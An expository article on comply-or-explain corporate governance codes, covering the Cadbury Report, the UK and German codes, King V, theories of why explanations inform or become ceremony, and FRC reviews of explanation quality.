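# Comply-or-explain codes and the quality of the reasons given for deviating

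## How comply-or-explain codes work

A comply-or-explain code is a published set of recommendations that an organisation may decline to follow if it publishes its reasons. Such codes are a form of soft law, meaning norms that are not legally binding in themselves. Nearly all of them concern corporate governance, the system by which boards direct and control companies. The first influential one appeared in Britain in 1992, and more than fifty countries later imitated it, according to *Applying ‘Comply-or-Explain’* (Seidl, Sanderson and Roberts, 2009). In August 2026 Japan applied the method to generative AI.

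A deviation is a decision not to follow a recommendation, and an explanation is the published reason for that decision. The code is little more than advice if readers cannot tell from the explanation why the deviation is justified.

### The Cadbury Report

In May 1991 the London Stock Exchange, the accountancy profession and the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which now maintains the British code, set up a committee under the businessman Adrian Cadbury. They worried that investors had lost confidence in company accounts and auditors. The Cadbury Committee's *Report of the Committee on the Financial Aspects of Corporate Governance* (1992) attributed this to loose accounting standards, the lack of a clear framework for making directors oversee their companies' financial controls, and commercial pressure that made it hard for auditors to stand up to demanding boards. Scandals at the bank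 BCCI and in Robert Maxwell's business empire, and a row over directors' pay, had kept the subject in the news.

The committee wrote a short Code of Best Practice. The Stock Exchange would then require every listed company registered in the UK to state in its annual report whether it complied, and to give reasons for any area where it did not. The committee asked companies to start making these statements in reports on financial years ending after 30 June 1993.

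The committee preferred a voluntary code to a statute because it thought a statute would set a minimum standard, and boards would be more likely to obey its letter than its spirit. A code could describe best practice and leave companies some room in how they carried it out, while pressure from shareholders would speed up its adoption. The committee also warned that legislation would probably follow if companies did not back the code. Seidl and colleagues add that, under this approach, rule-makers do not have to foresee every company's circumstances, and nobody has to build an agency to rule on each exception.

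The committee had some reservations about deviation. It told smaller listed companies that they could give reasons where they could not comply "for the time being", but that full compliance should remain their objective. The regulator has since become more accepting of deviation. The FRC's *Improving the quality of ‘comply or explain’ reporting* (2026) treats an explanation as evidence of better governance than box-ticking compliance, especially where a recommendation does not suit the company.

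### What is mandatory in the UK and what is optional

The FRC's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024) is the version now in force. It applies to financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2025, except for the provision on the board's declaration about the effectiveness of its internal controls, which took effect a year later. The code covers British and foreign companies with a London listing as a commercial company or a closed-ended investment fund.

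The Code contains lettered principles, which are broad statements of good practice, and numbered provisions, which are specific recommendations. Under Principle G, for example, no individual or small group should dominate the board's decisions, and leading the board should be clearly separated from running the business. Under Provision 9, one person should not be both chair and chief executive. Under Provision 11, at least half the board, excluding the chair, should be independent non-executive directors (directors with no management job and no compromising ties to the company).

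Neither kind of text binds a company on its own. The obligation comes from the listing rules, which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial markets regulator, makes and enforces. The overview in the FRC's *Corporate Governance* notes that these rules have statutory authority under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. The FCA's *UKLR 6.6 Annual financial report* requires a listed company to include two statements in its annual report.

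In one statement, the company must describe how it has applied the principles, in a way that lets shareholders evaluate what it did. Under the rule, the company does not have the option of explaining why it has not applied a principle.

In the other statement, the company must say whether it complied with all the relevant provisions throughout the year. If it did not, it must list the provisions concerned, explain its reasons and, for continuing requirements, give the period of non-compliance. For example, a company whose chair is also its chief executive can satisfy the listing rule by disclosing the combined role and explaining the reasons for it, but breaks the rule if it does not disclose the role. It must also still show how it applied Principle G.

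| Element | What the company must do | What it may choose |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Apply them and report how | The means of applying them |
| Provisions | Report any deviation | Whether to follow them |
| Explanation | Give reasons, and give them clearly | The content of the reasons |
| FRC guidance | Nothing | Whether to use it |

The listing rule refers only to "the company's reasons for non-compliance" and sets no standard for them. The requirement for clarity in the third row comes from Principle C, new in the 2024 Code, under which a board that reports a deviation should explain it clearly. The FRC has published tests of what counts as clear, but these are only guidance.

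The listing rule requires auditors to review only the parts of the compliance statement that concern Provision 6, on how staff can raise concerns, and Provisions 24 to 29, on audit and internal control. The Cadbury Committee had wanted auditors to review whatever they could verify objectively. The current rule does not require them to review a chair's length of service, though this is easy to verify.

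The codes leave shareholders to judge the explanations. The Cadbury Committee looked mainly to big institutions, such as pension funds and insurers, to use their influence as owners, and it described the compliance statement as a ready-made agenda for their approaches to boards. Seidl and colleagues divide the shareholders' task into evaluation and enforcement. Investors decide whether a deviation is justified, and if they think it is not, they sell, vote against the board or pay less for the shares. The system therefore assumes that investors read the explanations and care enough to act. The committee recognised this, writing that the institutions' readiness to use their power depended on whether they saw it as their responsibility to change companies when necessary rather than sell their shares.

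### A chair who stays too long

An invented company illustrates how the 2024 Code and the listing rule work. Its financial year is the calendar year. Its chair joined the board as an ordinary non-executive director on 1 March 2017 and became chair in 2021.

Under Provision 19, a chair should not remain in post beyond nine years from first joining the board. The Cadbury Committee set no limit in years. It warned only that non-executives who stay too long may lose some of their independent edge, and it recommended appointing them for specified terms. The FRC confirms, in its published answers to questions about the current Code, that the nine years count from the date the person joined the board, in whatever post. The chair's nine years therefore end on 1 March 2026. She does not have to resign, because the limit is a provision and the board may deviate from it.

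In late 2025 the board decides to keep its chair in post until the spring of 2029, because the chief executive is about to leave and the directors do not want both posts to change hands at once. Provision 19 lets a board extend the nine years "for a limited time", particularly when the chair was already a non-executive director on appointment, provided that it explains clearly. An overrun of a few months might therefore count as following the provision. The Code does not define "a limited time", but three years is hard to describe that way, so this board treats its decision as a deviation. Either way, it must give shareholders a clear explanation. It also cannot opt out of Principle K, which concerns the length of service of the board as a whole and the regular refreshing of its membership.

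In May 2026 the company holds its annual general meeting. Under Provision 18, every director should stand for re-election each year, and the meeting papers should give specific reasons why each director's contribution remains important. Shareholders re-elect the chair comfortably. The listing rule has not yet required the company to explain her tenure, because the latest annual report covers 2025, when she was still within her nine years.

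The company must explain the deviation in its report on 2026, which it publishes in the spring of 2027. The statement names Provision 19, gives the period of non-compliance as 1 March to 31 December 2026, and sets out the reasons. A careful board would add how it weighed the alternatives, what it is doing about the risk that a long-serving chair grows too close to management, and when it expects to have a successor. By the time the report is published, more than a year has passed since the decision. A board that wants support will have spoken to its large shareholders well before then, but the listing rule covers a completed year and does not require earlier contact.

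At the meeting in May 2027, 26 per cent of votes go against the chair. She keeps her seat because a simple majority is enough, but Provision 4 applies when at least 20 per cent of votes oppose the board's recommendation. When the company announces the result, it should say how it will consult shareholders to understand the reasons for the vote. It should publish an update within six months and a final summary in the next annual report. Provision 4 is also comply-or-explain, so a company could decline to take these steps and explain why.

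No one rules on whether the board's reason was good enough. The FRC assesses the reporting of a random sample of 100 companies, but it leaves investors to judge particular deviations. Investors vote on a director rather than on the explanation itself, so some of the 26 per cent who voted against may have been unhappy about something else, such as the dividend.

### Other legal footings

In Germany, section 161 of the Stock Corporation Act requires the executive and supervisory boards of a listed company to declare every year that they "have been and are" complying with the code's recommendations, or to state which ones they are not applying and why (English text in the Government Commission on the German Corporate Governance Code's *Declarations of compliance*). The company must keep the declaration permanently available on its website. Because the declaration covers the present as well as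 the past, a German board has less room than the invented British one to put off disclosing a current deviation until the next annual report. Commerzbank's *Declaration of compliance with the German Corporate Governance Code* (2025) shows the usual form. The bank declares compliance since November 2024 with listed exceptions, including the recommendation that executives wait four years before drawing on long-term variable pay.

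Under the German code, companies must give reasons for deviating from recommendations but not from suggestions, while the code's principles merely restate the law, according to Haufe's *Corporate Governance Kodex soll verschlankt werden* (2026). Changes to the code can therefore change what companies must explain. In August 2026, when the 2022 version was still current, the Government Commission on the German Corporate Governance Code put a shorter version out for consultation and planned to adopt it that autumn. Its *German Corporate Governance Code 2026* (2026) proposes removing 13 of the 66 recommendations and suggestions in whole or in part, and turning two recommendations into suggestions. The recommendation to publish boards' rules of procedure would be removed. Companies that keep these rules private would no longer have to declare a deviation each year, and Haufe expects publication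 to decline further.

Article 20 of the Accounting Directive sets a common minimum requirement across the European Union. The UK wrote it into its own rulebook and has kept it there since leaving the EU. Under the FCA's *DTR 7.2 Corporate governance statements*, an issuer that departs from parts of its governance code must explain which parts and why, and an issuer that decides to follow none of the provisions must explain that decision. Companies that satisfy the listing rule on the UK Code automatically satisfy this duty. The directive applies to Dutch listed companies through Dutch law.

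South Africa uses a variant called apply and explain. The current text is the *King V Code on Corporate Governance for South Africa 2025* (2025), from the Institute of Directors in South Africa. It has 13 principles, down from 17 in its predecessor, and organisations report on it for financial years starting from 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Webber Wentzel's *King V launched in South Africa*. The code is generally voluntary, but the Johannesburg Stock Exchange's listing requirements oblige listed companies to apply it, according to the accounting firm Forvis Mazars' *King V Code*.

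An organisation that adopts King V applies every principle and explains any recommended practice that it has modified or not adopted. British companies must also apply every principle and may deviate from the detail, so the two systems are more alike than their labels suggest, but King V requires a fuller explanation. The IoDSA's *King V Disclosure Framework 2025* (2025) requires the organisation to go through the principles one at a time, list by number the practices it has not implemented, say why, and describe the compensating measures by which it still meets the principle's objective. The British listing rule requires the reasons but no account of what the company does instead. Under the previous King code, organisations chose their own format, and the institute's chief executive, Parmi Natesan, told IT-Online that the results often read as boilerplate, wording so general that it could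 appear in anyone's report.

### Three different failures

Complaints that companies "do not explain" run together three problems, and the invented chair can illustrate each of them.

Suppose first that the company reports full compliance for 2026 and does not mention Provision 19. This is an undisclosed deviation. The statement is false, but nothing in it would prompt a shareholder to ask a question. To catch the deviation, a reader has to compare the statement with facts from elsewhere, such as the date of the chair's first appointment. The FRC reports in its 2026 guidance that it found several companies that had claimed full compliance despite departing from one or more provisions.

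If the company names only Provision 19 and the dates, it has disclosed the deviation without giving a reason. Seidl and colleagues, who classified 708 deviations by British and German companies, call this pure disclosure. They use a separate category for companies that describe their alternative arrangement but do not justify it. Neither kind of statement satisfies the UK listing rule, which requires reasons. Anyone reading the statement can see that the reason is missing, so a shareholder at least knows what to ask about.

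In the third case the company discloses the deviation and adds that the directors are confident the chair continues to lead the board effectively. This is phrased as a reason, but any company could say it about any chair, and it doesn't explain why this board needs this person for three more years. Seidl and colleagues call such cases empty justification. The FRC quotes a nearly identical sentence from a real annual report, in which the company was explaining why its chair had not been independent on appointment. An empty reason arguably satisfies the wording of the listing rule, and no checklist will reliably detect it, so someone has to read the explanation and judge it.

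Some statements fall between these cases. The FRC objects to companies that declare full compliance "other than where expressly stated below" and leave readers to search the annual report for the exception. These companies have technically disclosed the deviation, but a busy investor may miss it.

The distinction matters for evidence as well as enforcement. A survey of compliance statements will count the company with the undisclosed deviation as fully compliant, and a survey of whether companies gave reasons will count the one with the empty reason as having given an explanation.

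## Theories of why explanations inform or become ceremony

An empty explanation has no consequences for a company unless someone notices that it is empty and acts. The economic case for comply or explain relies on investors to do this. Some sociologists of organisations give reasons to expect that nobody will, because writers and readers can both be content that an explanation has been given, whatever it says. Company lawyers have debated whether shareholders should keep judging explanations or a regulator should take over.

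### The premises of the economic case

Senior managers of a large listed company usually own only a small part of it, so they have some incentive to work less hard than they could, or to use its assets for themselves. Economists call the resulting losses, and the cost of preventing them, agency costs. Cheffins and Reddy (2022), in *Thirty Years and Done*, interpret the original British code as an attempt to reduce these costs by having boards watch managers and account to shareholders.

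Letting companies opt out is better than imposing the same arrangements by statute only if four things are true: companies differ in what they need, boards know what their own company needs and act on it, readers can tell a good reason from a bad one, and readers can penalise a company for a bad one.

Some evidence indicates that companies' needs differ. Arcot and Bruno (2018), in *Corporate Governance and Ownership*, studied companies under a voluntary code and found that those with a dominant shareholder deviated more often from standard practice but did not perform worse for it. They suggest that board monitoring matters less when a large shareholder already monitors the company.

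If companies did not differ, there would be no good deviations, and a law could produce the same boards without explanations. But companies may differ and investors may still prefer them to be alike. *Proxy Access and Optimal Standardization in Corporate Governance* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) presents a theory of this kind, in which investors prefer standardised terms. A fund with shares in hundreds of companies might well find one familiar arrangement cheaper to deal with than hundreds of tailored ones. A company could then choose the right board for itself and still have a lower share price as a result.

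It is more doubtful that boards choose the governance their company needs. Opponents of mandatory rules usually assume they do, but Barzuza (2016), in *Do Heterogeneous Firms Select Their Right “Size” of Corporate Governance Arrangements?*, points out that nobody had systematically tested this assumption. A company with an overbearing chief executive has good reason to appoint more independent directors, but the chief executive is also the person most likely to block them. The companies that most need constraints may therefore be the least likely to adopt them. If so, many published reasons for deviating will be mistaken or insincere, and the system will depend heavily on readers to catch them.

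Readers need both the ability to judge an explanation and some means of acting on it. Keay (2014), in *Comply or explain in corporate governance codes*, lists several obstacles to acting. A small investor can sell, but an investment policy or a contract may prevent a large fund from doing so, and selling a big block of shares may mean a heavy loss. A shareholder with a small stake may not think it worth monitoring the company closely enough to use its votes well. Shareholders who want to pursue a claim on the company's behalf need a court's permission, which is hard to get.

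Shareholders may also lack the motive to challenge poor explanations. Cheffins and Reddy argue that shareholders will plausibly enforce provisions that protect their own returns, but that they are much less certain to enforce those that protect employees or other groups, which the UK Code has increasingly included. Only shareholders can remove directors or vote on their pay, so nobody else can step in if they are not interested. Iain MacNeil and Xiao Li suggested in 2006 that investors may also rely on something other than the explanation, such as the company's financial performance. If poor explanations have no consequences, a board has little to gain from writing a good one, even when its readers could tell the difference.

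### A numerical illustration

In this invented example, complying with a recommendation leaves a company's value unchanged. Among the companies that want to deviate, 40% have a good reason, and deviating adds 2 to their value. At the other 60%, deviating mainly suits the managers and subtracts 3. Boards care about the share price. Investors know these percentages but cannot tell which companies have a good reason.

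Investors will then price every deviation at the average:

0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 3 = −1

A company with a good reason would be worth 2 more if it deviated, but its share price would fall by 1. Complying leaves the price unchanged, so the company complies and gives up a real improvement. Each switch like this lowers the average for the companies still deviating, to −1.75 once half the companies with good reasons have switched and to −3 once all of them have. At that price, companies with bad reasons also do better to comply, unless their managers value the arrangement more than the share price. The code then works like a mandatory rule, although nobody decided that it should.

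The result depends on what share of deviating companies have good reasons. If exactly 60% did, the average would be 0 and deviating would carry no penalty. If 80% did, the average would be +1, and a company with a bad reason could raise its share price by being mistaken for one with a good reason.

Now suppose that a company with a good reason can publish a fact that investors can check and that a company with a bad reason could not truthfully publish. Investors price the first company's deviation at +2. They infer that a company that deviates without publishing such a fact has a bad reason, and price its deviation at −3. Of the 100 companies, the 40 with good reasons now deviate and the other 60 comply. The 40 gain 2 each, for a total of 80, compared with 0 under a mandatory rule and −100 if all 100 had deviated. In this example, all the benefit of flexibility comes from investors' ability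 to tell the two groups apart.

If the company instead writes that its board believes the arrangement is in shareholders' best interests, investors learn nothing, because the 60% with bad reasons can publish the same sentence just as easily. Investors therefore go back to pricing every deviation at −1. Some of the boards that write the sentence may be sincere, but they have no way to show it.

Real explanations differ in the same way. In *Corporate Governance in the UK*, Faure-Grimaud, Arcot and Bruno (2005) sorted explanations by whether they gave specific, verifiable facts about the company's circumstances. Under the code at the time, companies were supposed to name a senior independent director to whom others could take concerns. BBA explained in 1998 that it had not yet done so because three new non-executives had joined within the past year, which anyone could check, and the board needed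 time to settle. Reuters wrote in 1999 that it considered such an appointment "unnecessary at present", which gives a reader nothing to check.

A checkable fact does not by itself show that a reason is good, because a board with a bad reason might also have three new directors. The fact helps distinguish good reasons from bad ones only to the extent that companies with good reasons are more likely to be able to state it. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues did not judge whether the reasons made business sense, and they admit that their count of good explanations is therefore optimistic.

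Companies also have to pay to design and defend their own arrangements. *Governance Quality in a “Comply or Explain” Governance Disclosure Regime* treats a company's choice of a standard practice as a sign that a tailored alternative would have cost more, even when the standard practice is not the best one for that company. In the illustration, a company with a good reason to deviate would still comply if the alternative cost more than 2 to work out and justify.

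Faure-Grimaud and colleagues turned this reasoning into a rough measure of whether a particular recommendation should stay optional. Because flexibility is useful when companies have good reasons to deviate but harmful when they have none, they divided the number of specific explanations by the number of deviations with no explanation. For the recommendations on the number and independence of non-executive directors, unexplained deviations outnumbered specific explanations. Since at least 95% of companies already followed both recommendations, they concluded that little would be lost by making both compulsory. The measure misses companies that had good reasons but did not disclose them, though Faure-Grimaud and colleagues find it puzzling that a company would do that.

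### Explanation as ceremony

The economic account assumes that readers want to know whether an arrangement works. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, doubted that outsiders usually do. Writing about schools, hospitals and businesses in general, fifteen years before the Cadbury Report, they tried to explain why modern organisations have so much formal structure, such as departments, programmes and written policies, when researchers kept finding that the daily work was only loosely connected to it.

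Meyer and Rowan argued that formal structure brings legitimacy, meaning that outsiders accept the organisation as proper and do not question its conduct. People share ideas about what a proper organisation has, such as a personnel department or a safety programme. Meyer and Rowan call these ideas myths because people take them for granted, whether or not anyone has shown that they work. An organisation that adopts them gets money and support more easily, while one that leaves them out looks negligent. In one of their examples, econometric analyses can make a company's plans look sound to investors even though "no one may read, understand, or believe them".

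The recommendations of a governance code could easily become myths in this sense. An audit committee may be useful, but a company would want one even if it weren't, because not having one looks bad. A published explanation could serve the same purpose for a company that deviates, by showing that the board follows the proper procedure.

General rules often fit a particular organisation badly. According to Meyer and Rowan, an organisation that openly admits the expected structure does not suit its work undermines its own legitimacy, while promising to reform concedes that its present structure is wrong. Companies explaining deviations from a code do similar things when they say frankly why a recommendation does not suit them or give an assurance that they will comply later. Under this theory, boards therefore have an incentive to avoid frankness whether or not their reason for deviating is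 good.

According to Meyer and Rowan, organisations tend to keep the expected structure without following it in their actual work, which they call decoupling. A company might appoint the recommended number of independent directors while the chief executive makes all the decisions before the board meets. It could then truthfully report that it complies with the provision on independent directors. Better explanations would not help with this kind of ceremony, because there is no deviation to explain.

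Outsiders such as accrediting bodies, trustees and government agencies often accept an organisation's credentials at face value, because inspecting them would signal distrust and might turn up something awkward. Meyer and Rowan expected this most where results are hard to assess. Customers can inspect a car and complain about it, but it is much harder to show that a school has taught a graduate badly. Board oversight is more like schooling in this respect, since a company can do well for years under a weak board.

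Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether this is harmful overall. They thought people who publicly commit to a structure often work harder behind the scenes to make things go well. An explanation that gives investors no information might still have led the directors to discuss the matter before signing it, although this does not necessarily follow from the theory.

DiMaggio and Powell (1983) describe three pressures that lead organisations in the same field to resemble each other: coercive, mimetic and normative. Coercive pressure comes from the law and from those an organisation depends on, which for a listed company would include its large shareholders. Mimetic pressure leads managers to imitate other organisations, especially when they are unsure what to do. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members learn similar ideas of good practice and carry them between employers.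 A company secretary who has to explain a deviation, and does not know what will satisfy investors, might look at what other companies wrote or ask a law firm that advises several of them, so explanations can end up alike without anyone being cynical.

Boxenbaum warns in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* that many researchers treated similarity as the cause of a practice's spread, when it is only a possible result. Similar explanations also do not prove that companies copied each other. Two companies that have each just lost a chief executive may write nearly the same explanation because they have nearly the same reason for deviating.

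### Should a regulator judge the reasons?

In a 2009 article on the limits of what he called informal conformance, the company lawyer Marc Moore doubted that investor pressure was enough to make the British code work. Keay, who cites him, argues for a regulator with the power to decide whether companies actually comply and, if they do not, whether their explanations are adequate.

A regulator with a duty to investigate would avoid a problem that better-informed shareholders could not solve by themselves. A shareholder who investigates an explanation pays the whole cost, while all the others share the benefit, so each has a reason to leave it to someone else. Keay also mentions a milder idea from the lawyer Eva Micheler, a website where shareholders could review and rate companies. The site would help them share what they learned but would not oblige anyone to investigate.

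In a 2011 consultation paper on corporate governance, the European Commission raised the question of whether regulators should judge explanations, and the FRC opposed the idea. The main worry is that such oversight would turn the code into mandatory rules with a list of permitted exceptions. Once a regulator had accepted some reasons and rejected others, lawyers would collect the accepted ones and companies would copy them. A company with an unusual reason might comply rather than risk a refusal.

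This worry is much stronger if the regulator rules on whether a deviation is justified, because it would then be making the board's decision for it. A regulator could instead check only that an explanation contains specific facts and that the facts are true. In the numerical illustration, investors need no more help than that, provided the facts distinguish good reasons from bad ones.

Faure-Grimaud and colleagues observe that a compulsory rule with well-defined exceptions would not penalise companies whose good reasons fit those exceptions, and that a grace period could deal with temporary problems such as the sudden resignation of a chief executive. The rule would still penalise companies with good reasons that nobody foresaw, so the value of flexibility depends largely on how common such companies are.

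Defenders of comply or explain think it has advantages even if readers judge explanations imperfectly. Hamilton (2011), in *UK regulator endorses comply or explain*, reports the FRC's view that codes can adapt regularly to changing markets and raise standards gradually. According to Hamilton (2009), Paul Boyle, then the FRC's chief executive, argued that mandatory requirements would not necessarily improve how managers behave. This is the decoupling problem, which applies to laws as much as to codes. Nordberg (2015), in *Comply or explain*, argues that because people disagree about what good governance is and whom it should benefit, a system that allows reasonable exceptions is more practical than one based on a supposedly settled answer.

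Cheffins and Reddy share Keay's doubts about how the system works but want the opposite remedy. They think the choice to deviate is partly an illusion, because investors expect compliance whatever the circumstances and pay little attention to explanations. For a company already struggling with its reporting duties, complying with an unsuitable provision may be easier than defending a deviation. Some provisions only call for disclosure, and it makes little sense to explain why one has not disclosed something. Cheffins and Reddy would abolish the Code and require companies to describe their governance without comparing it with a list of recommended practices. Investors would then have no checklist, but they would also lose the signal that a company is doing something unusual and would have to work out for themselves which arrangements to question.

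### What to look for in the evidence

The theories make different predictions about what companies write, how many comply and how investors respond. The middle column below shows the economic account with one premise removed, as in the first part of the numerical illustration.

| | Readers can judge and act | Readers cannot tell reasons apart | Explanations are ceremony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Specific, checkable, and revised when circumstances change | General, since detail earns nothing | Accepted phrases, similar across companies and stable over time |
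| Compliance | Incomplete, with more deviation where needs differ | Close to complete if most deviations are bad and boards care about the share price | High, especially on matters that outsiders can see |
| Market response | Good reasons treated like compliance or better, bad ones penalised | All deviations treated alike | A response to whether the form is right, with little attention to content |

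High compliance is weak evidence for any of these accounts. It fits the second and third columns, but it would also occur if the recommendations suited nearly every company. Low compliance is ambiguous too. *Governance Quality in a “Comply or Explain” Governance Disclosure Regime* found that fewer than 7% of the companies in its sample followed every recommended practice, and it offers two possible explanations, that companies were tailoring their governance to their needs or that they were avoiding serious reform.

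Wording is more informative, particularly when researchers follow the same company for several years. If the board and the business change but the explanation stays the same, it probably never described the company's circumstances. Identical wording at different companies is less conclusive, although there is evidence that some companies copy.

If investors read explanations and price them correctly, the share price should move when the company publishes, and later risk-adjusted returns should not differ much between companies with good and bad explanations. If a difference appears only in later returns, the explanations contained useful information that investors had missed. Well-run companies may also write better explanations because they do most things better, in which case an explanation could predict performance without having influenced anybody.

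If Keay is right about oversight, explanations should become more specific where an authority checks them, whereas if his opponents are right, they should become more alike. Both could happen at once if companies learn to supply the kind of detail the authority asks for, so researchers who count specific explanations would also need to check whether the details differ from one company to the next.

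## What regulators ask of an explanation, and what their reviews find

The UK listing rule sets no standard for the reasons it requires, but the FRC and the European Commission have each published a non-binding description of a good explanation. The FRC's annual reviews give some official evidence of how often companies' explanations fit its description.

### The FRC's five criteria and the Commission's version

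Under the FRC's guidance of March 2026, a good explanation gives the background, makes a convincing case for the alternative, deals with the risks, sets out a timescale, and is understandable and persuasive. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation on the quality of corporate governance reporting (‘comply or explain’)* (2014) sets out similar criteria.

| | FRC guidance | Commission Recommendation |
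|---|---|---|
| Background | Name the provision and describe the circumstances | Name the recommendation, say how the company departed from it, and refer to features such as size or ownership |
| Rationale | Describe the alternative and give convincing reasons for it | Give the reasons and, where there is an alternative measure, explain how it meets the recommendation's aim or helps governance |
| Risks | State actual or possible risks and what the board is doing about them | No separate item, but readers should be able to assess the consequences |
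| Timescale | Say whether the deviation is temporary or indefinite, and when it should end | If it is temporary, say when the company expects to comply |
| Clarity | Use plain language and enough detail, and be persuasive | Be clear, accurate, comprehensive and easy to find |
| Decision | No item | Describe how the company took the decision |

The Commission asks how the company decided to deviate, and the answer matters most when the deviation benefits someone on the board. If a chair stays beyond the usual limit, investors would like to know whether the chair took part in the discussion. The FRC does not ask how the decision was made, but it does ask directly about risks, which boards are reluctant to raise.

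The Commission and the FRC also differ over what an explanation is for. Both want readers to be able to assess the consequences of a deviation, but the FRC also wants the explanation to persuade them. A board that frankly described a doubtful arrangement would pass the Commission's test and fail the FRC's, although investors would have learned what they needed to know. The economic case for comply or explain requires that readers can tell good reasons from bad ones, and the Commission's test is closer to that requirement.

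The FRC has relaxed its approach. In the first edition of the guidance, from February 2021, it expected companies to address all five criteria. In 2026 it called them a "helpful checklist" and let companies decide how much attention each one needs. It has also dropped its warnings that companies must explain an indefinite deviation afresh every year and that shareholders' support is no substitute for reasons. The listing rule still requires reasons in every annual report, so companies' legal duty has not changed.

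### Marking a weak explanation

Provision 9 covers the chair's independence on appointment and the separation of the chair and chief executive roles. The FRC's guidance quotes three weak explanations for departing from it. In one, the board supports its chair's appointment "to retain their skills and experience and ensure continuity of service for customers".

This explanation scores nothing for background because it omits the reason the chair was not independent. The chair might have been the company's chief executive, a large shareholder or a paid adviser, and each would worry an investor for a different reason.

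The quoted board's explanation earns a little credit for its rationale because it gives skills and continuity as reasons. But almost any chair has skills and experience, an objection that the FRC's *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting 2024* (2024) makes to companies that keep a chair beyond nine years for the same reason. The guidance calls for an explanation of why a new, independent chair might not do the job as well or better, and the board does not mention that possibility.

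The explanation does not mention risks, such as the effect of a non-independent chair on how freely other directors speak. It gives no timescale either, although "continues to support" in the full sentence hints that the arrangement is open-ended. The sentence is easy to understand, but it is not persuasive on the FRC's test because it does not show that the benefits of keeping this chair outweigh those of appointing an independent one.

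The 2021 edition contains what looks like the original of this sentence, and the original is slightly better. It gives some background by stating that the board unanimously supported the appointment when the company listed. It also refers to "my appointment", so the chair was the one explaining why the company did not have an independent chair. A reader who knew the Commission's list would ask whether the chair had taken part in the board's decision.

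In an invented example of a full explanation, a company says that its chair was not independent when appointed because she had founded the company and run it until it listed in 2022. Two customers provide 45% of its revenue under contracts that she negotiated and that end in 2028. The nomination committee met without her, interviewed two outside candidates and concluded that neither could take over those relationships before the contracts came up for renewal. She might dominate the chief executive, whom she trained, so the senior independent director now approves the board's agendas and the non-executives meet without her every quarter. The company will appoint an independent chair by its annual meeting in 2029.

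Shareholders could check much of this, including the listing date, the company's dependence on two customers and, eventually, whether she leaves on time, but not whether the outside candidates were unsuitable. The answer also draws attention to that dependence, so a board might well prefer a vaguer sentence.

### Two explanations that the FRC praised

The FRC's example of a good explanation comes from Rolls-Royce's *Annual Report 2019*. The company reported complying with every provision except Provision 32, under which the chair of the remuneration committee should have served on a remuneration committee for at least 12 months before being appointed. It said that the exception concerned Irene Dorner's appointment as chair and gave the page number of the explanation. The previous chair, Ruth Cairnie, had left to make time for her other commitments after becoming chair of Babcock, according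 to Rolls-Royce's *Directorate Change*. The FRC found that the explanation met all five criteria, including a clear timescale and an account of the risks and what the company was doing about them.

This deviation was much easier to explain than a non-independent chair. One director had left, and her successor was short of a particular kind of experience that she would gain in the job. The FRC says a convincing rationale should be straightforward to give when a sudden resignation makes a deviation unavoidable. Some of the contrast between Rolls-Royce and the weak examples therefore comes from the companies' situations rather than from how well they wrote their explanations.

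The FRC's *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2023) reprints an explanation of a harder case, from the packaging company Smurfit Kappa. Its chair, Irial Finan, joined the board in February 2012 and passed the nine-year limit in 2021. The board consulted shareholders and decided to keep him until the 2025 annual meeting at the latest. The company reported that over 93% of votes supported his re-election in 2022, named the outside evaluator who reviewed the board, and said which director was looking for his successor and what she would do in 2023.

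The FRC gives this explanation credit on all five criteria, too. Yet Smurfit Kappa does not explain in the passage why it needed Finan for the extra years. It refers readers to two pages of the previous year's report, and the FRC accepts that reference as a convincing rationale. The passage does contain evidence that he was good at the job, such as internal evaluations that found his performance exceptional. This is close in substance to the empty assurance, quoted in the FRC's guidance, that a chair continues to lead effectively. Smurfit Kappa's version is more useful because it adds names, dates and a vote that readers can check, and an end date they can hold the board to.

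### How many companies deviate, and how well they explain

In 2009 the RiskMetrics report, a study for the European Commission, found that most explanations in the EU were not informative enough and that many member states did not adequately monitor how companies applied their codes. A European association of directors' institutes, ecoDa (2020), lists the report among the projects it contributed to, so the criticism did not come only from investors. When the Commission issued its Recommendation five years later, it had seen gradual improvement but thought there was room for more.

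The FRC's reviews give more recent figures for the UK. Each year the FRC examines a different random sample of about 100 companies, from the largest on the London market to small ones.

In its November 2020 review, the FRC identified 74 deviations in the sample and considered only four of the explanations, about 5%, to be of high quality. Most were inadequate, and one deviation had no explanation. Sixteen companies departed from Provision 9, more than from any other provision, and the FRC found none of their explanations satisfactory.

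The FRC's later judgements are mostly qualitative. In 2023 it saw a slight improvement and suggested that companies say more about risks. It found explanations often vague in 2024, increasingly clear in 2025, and inconsistent in quality in 2026. Explanations have probably improved since 2020, but these remarks don't show by how much, and the FRC was applying its own criteria.

The number of companies that reported a deviation is easier to follow.

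| Year of review | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies reporting a deviation | 42 | 64 | 73 | 63 | 28 | 25 | 39 |
| Companies reporting none | 58 | 36 | 27 | 37 | 72 | 75 | 61 |

Most of the fall in 2024 seems to come from one provision. Provision 38, introduced in 2018, says that executives' pension contributions should be in line with those of the workforce. Many companies had contracts with their executives that promised more. In 2023, 36 companies reported departing from Provision 38, and 31 of them said they had complied by the end of 2022 or would do so in 2023. Two years later only three companies departed from it, according to the FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025). Without those 36 companies, the 2023 figure would be 27, almost the same as the total for 2024.

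In 2023 the FRC interpreted the growth in deviations since 2020 as a sign that companies were benefiting from the freedom to choose their own arrangements. Its figures support this only weakly, because the largest group of deviating companies intended to comply and was waiting for old contracts to end or change.

The 2026 increase looks more like a matter of choice. According to the FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026), the most common deviations concerned the chair's independence, the chair's tenure and annual reviews of the board's performance. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Corporate Reporting* (2026) notes that almost all of the 39 companies clearly identified the provisions concerned. Companies therefore seem to have become fairly good at disclosing which provisions they depart from, but the reasons they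 give are still uneven in quality.

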